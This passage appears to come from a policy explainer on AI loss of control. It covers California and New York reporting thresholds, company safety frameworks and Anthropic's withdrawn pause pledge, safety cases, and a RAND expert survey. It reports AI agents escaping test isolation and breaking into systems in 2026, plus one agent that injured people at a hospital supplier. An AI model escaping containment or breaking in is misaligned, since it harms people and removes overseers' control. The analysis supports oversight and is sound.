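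Suppose the agent at the hospital supplier had run on a downloaded model that a hobbyist had modified. The hobbyist would have no duty to report in California or New York, because a "frontier developer" there is someone who has used, or intends to use, over 10²⁶ computing operations of their own. The original developer might have to report the injury if it learned of it, since its model would still be involved, but it could do little to stop the agent. A shutdown requirement is still worthwhile before release, when every copy should be on the developer's machines. All the larger escapes of 2026 began before release or in company tests.

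### Promises that companies can change

Companies made promises about loss of control before most of these laws existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and publish how they would handle them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty had not published a safety framework.

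Anthropic wrote the first such policy in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing a collective action problem in which a company that pauses alone may fall behind while others continue. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds the risk could rise gradually, with no single increase large enough to make anyone stop.

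The collective action problem is real, but it also makes such a promise weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. Anthropic did pause some training in August 2026, even though it had already withdrawn the pledge. Its agents' break-ins probably influenced that decision more than any policy document did.

The state laws make such promises enforceable only while they remain in a company's published framework. If a large developer ignores a commitment to pause that is still in its framework, the state can fine it. But the developer can remove the commitment without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers who rely on a particular commitment should therefore check that it is still in the framework.

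A stricter rule could require a safety case, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A developer would then have to show why its test system could contain an agent, whereas a framework only requires it to describe its approach. However, OpenAI had tested the isolation that failed in July 2026, and a safety case written in June might well have relied on those tests.

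### What specialists expected of such measures

In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy how well different measures would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results. The experts judged how desirable and feasible eleven kinds of measure were over three rounds, and could revise their views between rounds, an approach known as the Delphi method.

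They were not optimistic about most of the eleven, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI came last. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

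Illinois has since passed a law requiring audits, so mandatory audits were more feasible than the experts supposed, at least in one state. Their effect on safety won't be known until well after 2028. The experts' faith in voluntary standards now looks less justified, given the eight companies that published nothing and Anthropic's change of policy. All 24 experts answered before the first state law passed and well before the incidents of 2026, and a panel that small could give a different ranking today.

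Preferring disclosure still seems sound, because outsiders can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers there must give such staff an anonymous internal channel. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal safe harbours for researchers, which would protect people who look for flaws in good faith from lawsuits and prosecution. None of the three state laws includes a safe harbour, so an outside researcher who finds a way out of a developer's test system still has to consider the legal risk before telling anyone.
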